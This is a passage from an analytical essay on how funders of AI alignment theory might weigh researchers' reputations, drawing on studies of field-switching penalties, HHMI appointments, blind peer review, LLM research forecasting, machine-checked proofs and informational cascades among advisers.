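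Low impact may lead scientists to change area, which would explain some of the negative correlation between switching and later citations. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that scientists whose papers had done well were less likely to change area next time. Among physicists with similar past success, the correlation almost vanished.

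They then separated how often scientists switched from how far they went. Those who switched often but stayed close to their previous work did best. In the main comparison, their future papers received up to 19% more citations than those of scientists who switched rarely but went far. Only about 14% of the physicists were in the group that did best, and the pattern also appeared in chemistry and biomedicine. The researchers adjusted for many other differences, but scientists who keep finding good problems close to their previous work may have had better judgement from the start. David Baker's turn to machine learning also stayed close to his previous work.

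*Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) reports the most favourable results for large moves. It compares the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16. The further physicists had moved, the more likely they were to have raised their average citations, even after adjustment for how heavily each field cites. The correlation was strong, at 0.78, but it was calculated from averages for groups of physicists who had moved similar distances, so it greatly overstates how well distance moved predicts an individual's results.

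Yu and colleagues warned about survivor bias. A physicist who changed direction, failed and stopped publishing might never reach 16 papers, and so would be missing from the sample. This is a severe problem for a funder, who has to decide before anyone knows who will keep publishing.

Still, these results need not contradict the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues measure a pivot by comparing a paper with its author's work from the previous three years. If a logician moves into alignment theory and stays, the first alignment papers will count as large pivots, but after several years new ones will count as small. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when they compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work, but they did not track how long people who moved permanently took to recover. Perhaps most people do worse at first after a move, and those who persist eventually do well.

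Research on hot streaks, the periods when a person's best works come close together, offers a hint on this question. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) qualifies the claim that good papers appear at random, although its model agrees with the earlier model about differences between scientists. According to the literature review in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, hot streaks tend to follow a period of exploration. A funder that judged a theorist during that period might give up too soon, though much exploration presumably leads to no streak.

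### Applying the evidence to alignment theory

Hill and colleagues estimate that moving to a new field lowers the chance of a high-impact paper by roughly 40%, based on the typical increase in pivot size when a scientist enters another of 22 broad fields. This figure is an average across scientists, so it doesn't show how well a researcher's reputation predicts success after the move. Suppose that half of a group of scientists are eminent and produce hits 15% of the time, while the other half do so 5% of the time, for an average of 10%. After everyone changes field, the average falls by 40%, to 6%. The eminent might now succeed 9% of the time and the others 3%, so an eminent newcomer would still be three times as likely to succeed. Alternatively, both groups might now succeed 6% of the time, and the old record would be useless for choosing between them.

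The average penalty is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much predictive value a strong record loses after a move, which the earlier worked example about transfer assumed. A direct test would check whether, among scientists who made similar moves, those with better records did better afterwards.

There is some indirect evidence that past achievement predicts success after a short move between fields. The typical physicist in the study by Zeng and colleagues worked on about four major topics, while the Q of most physicists stayed nearly constant over their careers. Whatever Q measures, it seems to stay stable when a physicist changes topic within physics. This is encouraging for a machine learning researcher who turns to the theory of neural networks, but much less informative about a pure mathematician who turns to the question of how advanced AI might go wrong. Q might also stay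 stable partly because scientists keep their reputation and institution when they change topic.

Alignment theory also has fewer insiders than most subjects in the data. The penalty compares newcomers with people who stayed in a familiar area, but for many years nearly everyone who worked on alignment theory had come from another field. If every applicant for a grant would have to change field, the penalty lowers each applicant's chance of success but doesn't change their ranking much, unless some have further to move than others. This argument has weakened with time, because some people have now worked on these questions for a decade or more, and a funder may have to choose between an experienced insider and a famous newcomer.

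Citations are a poorer guide here than in physics or medicine. In a field with experiments, a paper whose ideas don't work usually loses readers, however well known its author is. In untested theory, researchers can go on citing one another's work on an agenda that will never matter. A newcomer may therefore receive more citations for extending a popular agenda than for doubting its relevance, even if the doubts are correct. So the penalty is mainly evidence about whether newcomers make progress that insiders recognise, and gives no direct evidence about whether they choose more or less relevant problems.

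The measure would also work badly on much of this research. Hill and colleagues noted that three small computer science fields were among the exceptions to the penalty, possibly because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. An author who cites this year's proceedings instead of last year's then appears to have changed fields when they haven't. Theorists who publish mainly on internet forums, as John Wentworth did, might hardly appear in the data.

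The penalty for changing fields persisted when the researchers compared scientists with themselves and adjusted for past impact, so being good at one's old subject does not generally remove it. A funder could object, with some justification, that the average does not apply to the exceptional people it chooses. Many of the pivots in the data are probably side projects or single papers with a colleague from another department, and somebody who plans to spend five years on a problem is in a different position. A grantmaker may also know things about an applicant that no database records. But the funder still needs evidence that it can recognise which newcomers will adapt, and the published scores of grantmakers' forecasts contain no such evidence for theory.

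Moving can still be a good bet despite the penalty. On the raw figures, the smallest pivots are about 3.4 times as likely to become hits as the largest (7.4/2.2). If a success in alignment would be worth ten times as much as one in the researcher's old field, the researcher should still move, and a hits-based funder should still pay for it. But when choosing between two people for the same problem, the funder should, other things being equal, prefer the one whose earlier work is closer to it, even if the other person is more famous.

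Before committing much money, the funder can also offer a newcomer a six-month grant to learn the subject and produce some work in it. The funder could then judge that work instead of extrapolating from a different field. Adam Gleave's assessment of Shimi similarly relied on recent work, and Sempere's review of past grants gives some support to this approach. The grant should test how the person learns and chooses problems, because six months is probably too soon to expect their best results.

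## What happens when funders back people instead of projects

Some funders go much further than a six-month trial and pay an accomplished scientist for years of whatever research that scientist thinks best. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, does this in biomedicine, and its investigators have written many more highly cited papers than prizewinning scientists on ordinary government grants. The main study of HHMI tried to measure what time and freedom do for scientists who were already outstanding. It offers much less evidence on how well a reputation predicts success, particularly in a new field, though admirers of the approach treat HHMI's record as proof that funders should back people instead of projects.

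### Long appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Appointments lasted five years, and HHMI let its investigators change direction and urged them to take risks. According to the blog Nintil, HHMI renews more than 80% of appointments, gives anyone it drops another two years of support, and typically funds an investigator for about 16 years. The comparison scientists relied on NIH, whose standard grant funds a specific project for three to five years and stops at once if it isn't renewed.

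HHMI appoints people who have already done excellent work, so comparing them with average grantees would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. A 2009 draft of the study added a second comparison group of 92 scientists with MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects. *How to encourage big ideas* (Dizikes, 2009) reports that by 2006 the average HHMI investigator had published twice as many papers in the top 5% by citations as the average prizewinner, and three times as many in the top 1%. HHMI investigators had published about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT group, but 50% more in the top 1%.

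The HHMI investigators had much of their advantage over the prizewinners before HHMI appointed them. On the raw figures, they already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prizewinners did, and by the end they had 2.65 times as many. The later figure includes the earlier papers, so it understates the change.

To adjust for this head start, the researchers first estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from characteristics such as career age, earlier NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers from the scientist's own laboratory. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled appointees. In the usual version of this method, a prizewinner with an estimated chance p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance gives a weight of 1 and a 20% chance gives 0.25.

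The other adjustment was a before-and-after comparison like the one Hill and colleagues made for retractions. The estimated effect of an appointment was how much more the investigators' output rose than the weighted prizewinners' did.

By these methods, an appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by 96%. It also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after allowing for the papers' age. The investigators' keywords were newer than the prizewinners' and changed more after the appointment, which suggests that the investigators took up new topics. A wider range of journals also cited their work.

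Azoulay and colleagues treated the flops as evidence that HHMI did more than pick talented people, since talent alone would not easily explain why those people also failed more. But flops rose slightly less than total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35/1.39 ≈ 0.97). The share in the top 1% rose by about 40% (1.96/1.39 ≈ 1.41). People who were simply more able than the comparison group might also write more papers, fail about as often and have more big successes.

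### Doubts about the size of the effect

Nintil thought that an effect of nearly 100% might be too good to be true. The weighting corrects only for measured differences, and HHMI's judges interviewed candidates in person. The statistical model of HHMI's choices explained only 16% of the variation in who received an appointment, and much of the rest may reflect things the judges knew that weren't in the data.

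Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers by their past returns. Suppose two groups of scientists each averaged four top papers over the last five years. The first group is good enough to keep this up, while the second would normally produce two and has been lucky. If HHMI's judges can tell the groups apart, they will appoint the first. The second group will fall back to two papers, and the before-and-after comparison will make HHMI appear to add two papers per scientist even if the appointments changed nothing. In the data, the prizewinners' output of top papers did decline, and the study doesn't explain why.

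The 96% figure also depends on the method. It comes from the weighted estimate, which the researchers acknowledged is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. Their more robust before-and-after estimate is 43%, which would still be a large effect for a change in funding.

Azoulay and colleagues had reasonable replies to the worry about selection. Similar people judged the early-career prizes, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be much better at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. The HHMI investigators' earlier work had also been about as novel as the prize winners'. And universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Nintil answers that universities which knew HHMI's tastes would have nominated adventurous people anyway. Azoulay and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out judges with a gift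 for recognising scientists "destined to push the scientific frontier outward".

Azoulay told Dizikes that the study was only the first word on the subject and did not imply that NIH should turn itself into HHMI, since science also needs people to refine earlier breakthroughs. He has also said that it isn't clear how well the model would scale. HHMI supports only about 250 investigators, and if it appointed thousands, many would have weaker records and might do less with the same freedom.

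### Person, time, freedom, money and prestige

HHMI investigators differ from other scientists in who they are, how long their funding lasts, how freely they can use it, how much they receive and how much prestige comes with it. Because these differences occur together, the study can't separate their effects.

The extra money is probably smaller than it looks. HHMI spends roughly $1 million a year on each investigator, but the investigators' NIH funding fell relative to the prizewinners', from 1.35 times as much before appointment to 0.82 times as much by the end. Prestige may matter more. HHMI investigators each trained an average of 1.13 scientists who later won early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for prizewinners in the comparison group. Talented students presumably seek out famous laboratories and write some of those laboratories' best papers. Prestige could also attract more citations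 to work that is no better.

How much freedom researchers have is a matter of degree. Applicants for NIH grants have often done part of the work they propose, and they spend some of the money on other ideas. Many HHMI investigators also hold NIH grants for specific projects.

NIH's Pioneer Award pays about $700,000 a year for up to five years, and applicants submit a résumé and a broad summary of their plans instead of a detailed proposal. Nintil reviewed an evaluation of 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by Pioneers, HHMI investigators and other scientists. The experts rated the Pioneers' papers well above those of comparable NIH grantees and slightly below those of HHMI investigators. So a decade or more of support may not be essential, although Pioneers and HHMI investigators may have differed in other ways.

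The Pioneer evaluation also found that the same money spent on randomly chosen NIH grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. A hits-based funder would care more about the best papers. The Pioneers' most-cited work did beat that of the random grants, but Nintil found no figures for top papers per dollar. An earlier report found that 80% of applicants who missed the award at least partly pursued their idea with other money or none, so a funder of famous people may often be paying for work that would have happened anyway.

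The dispute about selection matters to a funder deciding whom to trust, because the extra top papers can't count in full both as an effect of HHMI's support and as evidence that its judges chose well. If the estimate of 96% is right, time, freedom, money and prestige caused the extra papers, and those papers are no evidence that the judges were good at choosing people. If Nintil's suspicion is right, the judges saw something in the appointees that their publication records didn't show, which would be good evidence for trusting expert judges of people.

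### Letting programme staff decide

Other schemes, like people-based giving, trust the judgment of a single staff member. From 1990 to 2006, programme directors at the US National Science Foundation could award Small Grants for Exploratory Research without outside review. The limit was $200,000 over two years for most of that time, and the average grant was less than $60,000. Researchers usually discussed an idea with a director, then wrote a proposal of a few pages.

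Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, assessed 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million, by interviewing staff, examining citations and patents, and surveying more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied. They concluded that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results, which they described as whole new fields of inquiry. They had expected only about 1% to be spectacular, so they thought the directors had been too cautious. Directors had also used only about 0.6% of the agency's budget at a 2001 review, when the limit was 5%.

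Taken literally, the 10% would mean about 500 new fields from $284 million, so the standard for "transformative" was probably lower than that description suggests. The evaluation relied heavily on the opinions of grantees and directors and had no control group, so it can't show that outside reviewers would have rejected the best ideas or chosen worse than the directors did.

Some of the individual successes are still impressive. One grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, before anyone had proposed the idea in a refereed journal. Several others went to mid-career researchers who were changing focus. These researchers mostly brought a new tool to a subject they already knew, so their success doesn't necessarily conflict with the pivot penalty. For instance, a psychologist who had long studied how people respond to threats began using virtual reality to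 create the threats. The grants also led quickly to outside review. Most grantees used or planned to use their results in an ordinary proposal, and 73% of those known to have submitted one won funding.

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, supplies better data because it collects outside reviews and then lets its programme directors overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 finished projects. They called a project "promoted" if it would not have been funded on scores alone. One battery programme received 74 proposals and funded nine, so any funded project outside the top nine scores counted as promoted. When proposals were ranked by average score, 55% of the finished projects were promoted, compared with the roughly 69% expected if directors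 had ignored the scores entirely.

When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about. They looked for a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who rated the proposal highly, even if another scored it low. Hits-based funders want this kind of judgement from their staff, but the directors were mostly judging projects. Reviewers' scores for scientific merit and likely impact helped predict which proposals the directors chose, while scores for the applicants' qualifications had little or no connection with the choice.

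Promoted projects did about as well as the others in publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, so overruling the reviewers seems to have done little harm in the short run. Nobody knows whether it helped, because the rejected high-scoring projects can't be observed as they would have been with funding, and a few years is too short to see whether a project transforms the energy industry.

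*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) compared NIH postdoctoral fellows who won through peer review with fellows whom staff had selected at their own discretion. Peer review was the better predictor of high-quality science and of later independence as a researcher. An earlier summary of the work, *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Science?*, defines success as an independent career with NIH funding. NIH's reviewers also influence who gets that funding, so the fellowship panels were partly predicting the opinions of similar panels.

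These studies may be compatible. ARPA-E's directors are technical experts who judge detailed plans for a programme they designed, while the NIH staff were judging people at the start of their careers, with little track record. Both results suggest that a funder should ask what a grantmaker knows before giving them discretion.

### How far the evidence applies to untested theory

HHMI's judges looked for scientists with an independent research agenda and at least one big success without their mentor's name on it. The investigators stayed in biomedicine, even when they took up new topics. The results therefore support giving time and freedom to people who have already excelled in the field where they will keep working. John Wentworth's grants from the Long-Term Future Fund are closer to this than a grant to a celebrated mathematician new to alignment would be. However, Wentworth's earlier work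 had not been tested by experiment, as the biologists' had. None of these studies shows whether a reputation earned in another field predicts who will succeed in untested theory.

Freedom is also safer to grant in biomedicine, because other laboratories can discover that an idea is wrong. Suppose that greater freedom raises the number of excellent ideas from 5 to 10 and the number of bad ones from 20 to 27. If experiments expose the bad ideas, the field gains five excellent ones and loses only the time and money spent on the bad ones. If nobody can tell the ideas apart, a researcher who picks one to build on will choose a good one 27% of the time (10/37), up from 20% (5/25), but nearly three-quarters of the follow-up work would still rest on a mistake.

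HHMI's first review of an investigator was lenient, but Azoulay and colleagues found that the second was much more sensitive to performance. ARPA-E had even clearer tests. Its battery programme set targets for energy stored per kilogram and for cost, and, according to the National Academies, directors must recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations. A funder of alignment theory can easily copy the lenient first review. By the second, it may have new theorems to examine, but its opinion of their relevance may still come from the advisers who originally recommended the researcher.

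## Experiments on judging research with and without the author's name

A funder that wants a second opinion on a researcher can send the work to outside reviewers, but a reviewer who recognises the author may respond partly to the name. Several research teams have measured this effect by showing the same work to different people with and without its author's identity. In one experiment, a famous name cut the share of reviewers who wanted to reject a paper by more than half. In another, names did not help reviewers predict which papers people would cite. Experts have also done badly when judging research ideas by content alone, which seems to strengthen the case for relying on reputation.

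### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua had written together. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was a beginner with 42. Both worked at the same university, so a difference in affiliation could not explain the results. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. No version of the paper was online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

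The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. When they opened the manuscript, roughly a third saw Inoua's name, a third saw Smith's and a third saw no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The odds that a reviewer would let the paper go forward were about 3.2 times as high with Smith's name as with no name, and about 6.5 times as high as with Inoua's. This matters to authors because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it sends back for revision in the first round.

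The author's name also changed reviewers' answers to narrower questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone raises ratings of things the rater has not properly examined. For a funder, this is more worrying than the change in verdicts. A reviewer could reasonably write that the evidence looks thin but the author deserves trust, and the funder could weigh the two separately. The funder can't do this if the author's fame makes the evidence itself look stronger to the reviewer.

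Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation. Of the researchers who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew from the invitation that Inoua was the author judged the paper less harshly than those who learned his name later, and not significantly more harshly than those who saw no name. Researchers who agree to review an unknown author's paper may therefore be unusually sympathetic, which would partly hide the disadvantage of being unknown.

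### Conferences and grant schemes

A single paper can't show how much authors' names usually affect reviews. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) assigned each of 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then checked whether the other reviewers were more favourable than this measure predicted.

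Having a famous author, meaning someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference, multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63. A paper with a 30% chance of a favourable review would have had about a 41% chance with a famous author. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company.

These figures may be too high, because the measure of quality was rough. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors wrote better papers in ways that the blind reviewers missed, reviewers who saw the names could have noticed the quality by reading and given higher scores without being influenced by the names. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see names favoured top institutions when bidding. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups of reviewers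 might therefore have differed in their interest in a given paper.

Grant applications are closer to what a hits-based funder reads. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on race in which the US National Institutes of Health removed applicants' identities from 1,200 applications. This halved the gap between the scores of White and Black applicants, but only because White applicants' scores got worse. Those scores could have worsened because reviewers no longer favored established applicants for their reputation, or because the applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were.

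Two private foundations have made hidden identities part of a grant scheme. One of them, the Beckman Foundation in the United States, removed names and institutions from early-career applications. Dementia Researcher's *anonymizing research funding applications could reduce prestige privilege* reports on a comparison of more than 2,000 applications from the four years before the change and the four years after. The comparison suggested that prestige counted for less once identities were hidden. The pool of applicants may also have changed over the eight years, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

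The other scheme, the Villum Experiment in Denmark, is for unorthodox research. Its reviewers do not know who the applicants are and do not confer. According to CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, each reviewer can award a "golden ticket" to one application, whatever the other reviewers think of it. One enthusiastic reviewer can therefore get a strange project funded, which hits-based funders value, but the reviewer has to judge the project without knowing the applicant's reputation.

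The Dutch Research Council tested the effect of withholding the full proposal instead of the applicant's identity. In a competition for awards of €800,000, it gave a random half of its panellists each applicant's CV and full proposal, and gave the rest the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) reports that withholding the proposals made no detectable difference to the rankings, though the summaries may have contained everything useful.

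### When it is reasonable to use a name

Reviewers who give weight to a name are not necessarily biased. An hour's reading leaves an imperfect impression, and what the author has done before is also evidence. Under simple assumptions, the most accurate estimate of a paper's quality is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (impression from reading) + (1 − w) × (average quality for authors with that reputation)

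w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance in quality among papers by authors with the same reputation, and N is the variance of the reader's errors. If the two are equal, the reader should give equal weight to the author's reputation and their own impression of the paper. If N is four times V, their own impression should get a fifth of the weight. Using a name is therefore reasonable if it makes judgements more accurate, but it becomes a bias if it changes them without improving accuracy or changes them too much.

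The finance experiment can't show which of these happened, because nobody knows how good the paper was. An experiment that could show this would need many papers, reviewers randomly assigned to see each one with or without the authors' names, and some later measure of the papers' quality.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, studied reviews of 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference. Two reviewers of each submission saw the authors' names and two did not, and reviewers could not choose their group. Each reviewer read a two-page summary and scored it from 1 to 10. Uchida counted the submissions' citations five years later.

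Seeing applicants' names affected which submissions reviewers would have accepted. If decisions had relied on named reviews alone, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than more senior applicants, after adjustment for other characteristics. This gap nearly disappeared with blind reviews alone. But seeing the names did not help reviewers predict citations. In both kinds of review, a submission that ranked 10 percentiles higher in reviewers' scores ranked on average 2.6 percentiles higher in citations. Uchida could rule out a loss of more than about five citations per accepted paper from switching to blind review, compared with an average of 26 citations per submission.

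Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since well-known authors may attract them for other reasons. But this should have given the named reviews an advantage, so the lack of one is more striking.

In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected of each submission, including how engaging the talk would be. Expectations about things other than the paper's quality, especially the talk, explained most of the gap between students and senior applicants, and mistaken beliefs about quality explained some of the rest. A funder could likewise ask its advisers exactly what they are predicting. An adviser may favour a famous theorist because that person would attract students, which can be a good reason for a grant but is not evidence for the theory.

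In a similar experiment on 530 conference submissions, neither blind nor named review strongly predicted which papers would succeed, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). Differences between reviewers mattered far more than whether they saw names. One of the researchers suggested choosing among the top submissions by lottery.

Uchida's result shows that experts can give weight to names for years, in their own field, without this improving their predictions. It doesn't prove that reputation is useless, because it concerns fairly crude signals such as seniority and university rank, and a grantmaker may know much more about an applicant.

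### Counting a reputation twice

Even if a name is good evidence, a funder can easily count it twice. Suppose the funder has already taken a researcher's strong record into account and puts the chance of success at 25%. If a reviewer as discerning as the adviser in the earlier illustration endorses the work without seeing the author's name, the odds triple and the chance rises to 50%.

Now suppose the reviewer sees a famous name, which multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 3.2, as Smith's name did in the finance experiment. The reviewer would endorse about 83% of the projects that will succeed, up from 60%, and 44% of those that won't, up from 20%. An endorsement would then multiply the odds of success by only 1.9, and the chance of success would be about 38%. A funder that treated the report as if the name had not influenced it would still put that chance at 50%. Criticism of a famous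 researcher's project, however, deserves more weight than usual, because the reviewer gave it despite the name.

Hiding names would avoid the problem, but it is hard in a small field. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* points out that reviewers in narrow specialities can often recognise applicants from their early data and self-citations. Few groups worked on the problems in the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy sent out in 2016, so anyone who knew the subject would probably have known who wrote them even with the names removed. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might not recognise the author, though, and could record a verdict before learning the name. The funder could then see how much the name changed the verdict.

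### Predicting which ideas will work

Blind review is only useful if reviewers can judge content, and one experiment suggests that this is difficult even in a field with quick tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, specialists guessed which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. Five specialists considered each of the 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best specialist on each topic reached 60%, but the researchers picked them by their results on the same questions, so luck must have helped.

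The specialists also barely agreed with each other. On average, a specialist's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, but each majority included the specialist's own vote, and five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time.

The sample was small, so although the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The researchers had also picked hard pairs, and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each, far less than a careful grantmaker would.

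The researchers' language model, which beat the specialists, was trained on the results of earlier papers and was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a much smaller model from 20% to 77%. Descriptions of ideas therefore contain information about which will work, and the specialists missed it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports a similar advantage over experts in neuroscience.

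A funder can also test such a system for sensitivity to reputation more easily than it can test an adviser. The researchers added the names of ten famous laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system remained accurate. But it learned from thousands of experiments with known results. Nobody could assemble a similar collection for the relevance of alignment theories, because no such results exist.

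Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested expert judgement of research ideas by having people carry them out. They used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an AI system. After experts had rated the written ideas, they were assigned at random to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. Other experts then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

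On a ten-point scale, the overall score of the AI system's ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The experts had clearly preferred the AI system's ideas before seeing results, but not afterward. Many of the first reviewers had assumed that a method would work, and one said that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed weak comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had almost entirely overlooked.

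Ratings made before the ideas were tested were little help even in ranking ideas from the same source. For human ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after testing was 0.16. For the AI system's ideas it was −0.09, and those rated most exciting before testing tended to be rated least exciting afterward. With so few projects, these figures are very uncertain, and the true correlation for human ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The experiment also covered only one narrow type of research. Still, one person could test each of these ideas in three months, while reviewers of untested theory never get to rate it again after a test.

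### Whether poor judgement of content favours reputation

If experts can't tell good ideas from bad ones by reading about them, it seems a funder should look at the person instead. The weighted average above partly supports this, since readers who make larger errors should give more weight to what they know about the author.

But the formula moves the estimate towards the average for authors with the same reputation, which helps a funder choose between applicants only if those averages differ. Suppose 10% of agendas are relevant, both among famous researchers and among everyone else. A funder that can't judge content at all should then give every agenda a 10% chance of being relevant, whoever proposed it. Its poor judgement should make it less confident about all the applicants, without leading it to prefer the famous ones.

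The specialists who compared pairs of research ideas did not see who had proposed them, so nobody knows whether names would have helped. Si and colleagues compared human ideas with an AI system's, which doesn't show whether eminent people's ideas survive testing better than other people's. Uchida tested whether adding names helped and found no improvement. The strongest evidence for reputation is still the finding that some physicists' papers consistently do better than others', but that finding concerns only citations within physics.

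In alignment theory, a researcher's record is a better guide to whether they will make progress than to whether their agenda is relevant, because many mathematicians have a record of proving hard theorems but very few have one of choosing relevant agendas. A funder that can judge neither the research nor the researcher could spread its money over several agendas, or choose by lottery among applicants who meet a basic standard.

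### Machine-checked proof

Funders now have less need to trust anyone about whether a theorem is true, because programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can check the proof. Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether the proof comes from an unknown student or a laureate, and anyone with a computer can repeat it.

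Writing machine-checkable proofs used to take experts so long that few did it, but AI systems can now do much of the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes its proofs in Lean. A proof checker will catch a sign error that a human referee misses, provided someone has formalised the step containing it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says it means. Suppose a theorist proves that every "safe agent" lets its operators switch it off. If the definition of a safe agent already includes letting operators switch it off, the theorem is trivially true. If the definition is so strict that no possible machine satisfies it, the theorem is also true, because no safe agent exists to be a counterexample. Lean would accept the proof in either case. A reader has to find the problem in the definitions. These are usually much shorter than the proof,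 so a funder could pay an independent mathematician to examine them closely.

A proof checker can't show whether the theorem matters for alignment, because the definitions may describe a coherent kind of agent that nobody will ever build. Relevance was also the main doubt Open Philanthropy's advisers had about MIRI's work in 2016, so machine-checked proofs of every result would not have resolved it.

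AI tools that make proofs easier to produce may even make a theorist's record less informative. A difficult theorem used to be good evidence of its author's ability, but it is much weaker evidence if an AI system found the proof. Earlier mathematical achievements will also be a poorer guide to what someone can add now. In the earlier illustration, an outstanding mathematician had a 60% chance of solving the problems of a relevant agenda and a competent one had a 20% chance. If AI tools raised both chances to 80%, either mathematician would have an 8% chance of success on an agenda that was 10% likely to be relevant. The funder would gain nothing by choosing the outstanding mathematician, but it could triple its chance of success by finding an agenda that was 30% likely to be relevant.

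## Models of how deference fixes an error in place

A funder's advisers often know one another's opinions of a work before they give their own, and hiding the author's name from them does not prevent this. Economists and philosophers have modeled what can happen when people form judgments after learning what others think. In one model, about a quarter of groups settle on the wrong answer, and adding more advisers makes no difference. These models are much simpler than any real research field, but they help identify the conditions under which a mistake persists. Untested theory meets several of those conditions.

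### Advisers who speak in turn

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which people do best to copy those before them, whatever their own information suggests. In one example, a referee learns that another journal has already rejected a paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee who hears about both rejections has even more reason to reject it, although the second rejection may have added little new evidence.

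The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose a funder asks several advisers whether an agenda is relevant, and the agenda is equally likely to be relevant or not. Each adviser studies it privately and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The advisers then give their verdicts one at a time, hearing the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. An adviser who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

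The first adviser has only her own impression, so she reports it. If the second adviser's impression matches her verdict, he agrees with her. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| First impression | Second impression | Chance | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Both right |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | Both right half the time, otherwise split |
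| Wrong | Right | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | Both wrong half the time, otherwise split |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Both wrong |

Both verdicts are therefore right 59.5% of the time (49% plus half of 21%), both are wrong 19.5% of the time, and they differ the remaining 21% of the time.

Suppose the first two advisers have endorsed the agenda, but the third has an unfavourable impression of it. The first endorsement multiplies the odds that the agenda is relevant by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After hearing the first endorsement, the second adviser would endorse a relevant agenda 85% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and an irrelevant one 65% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), so his endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.31. The third adviser's impression multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The product is about 1.31, so she should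 think the agenda is 57% likely to be relevant and endorse it.

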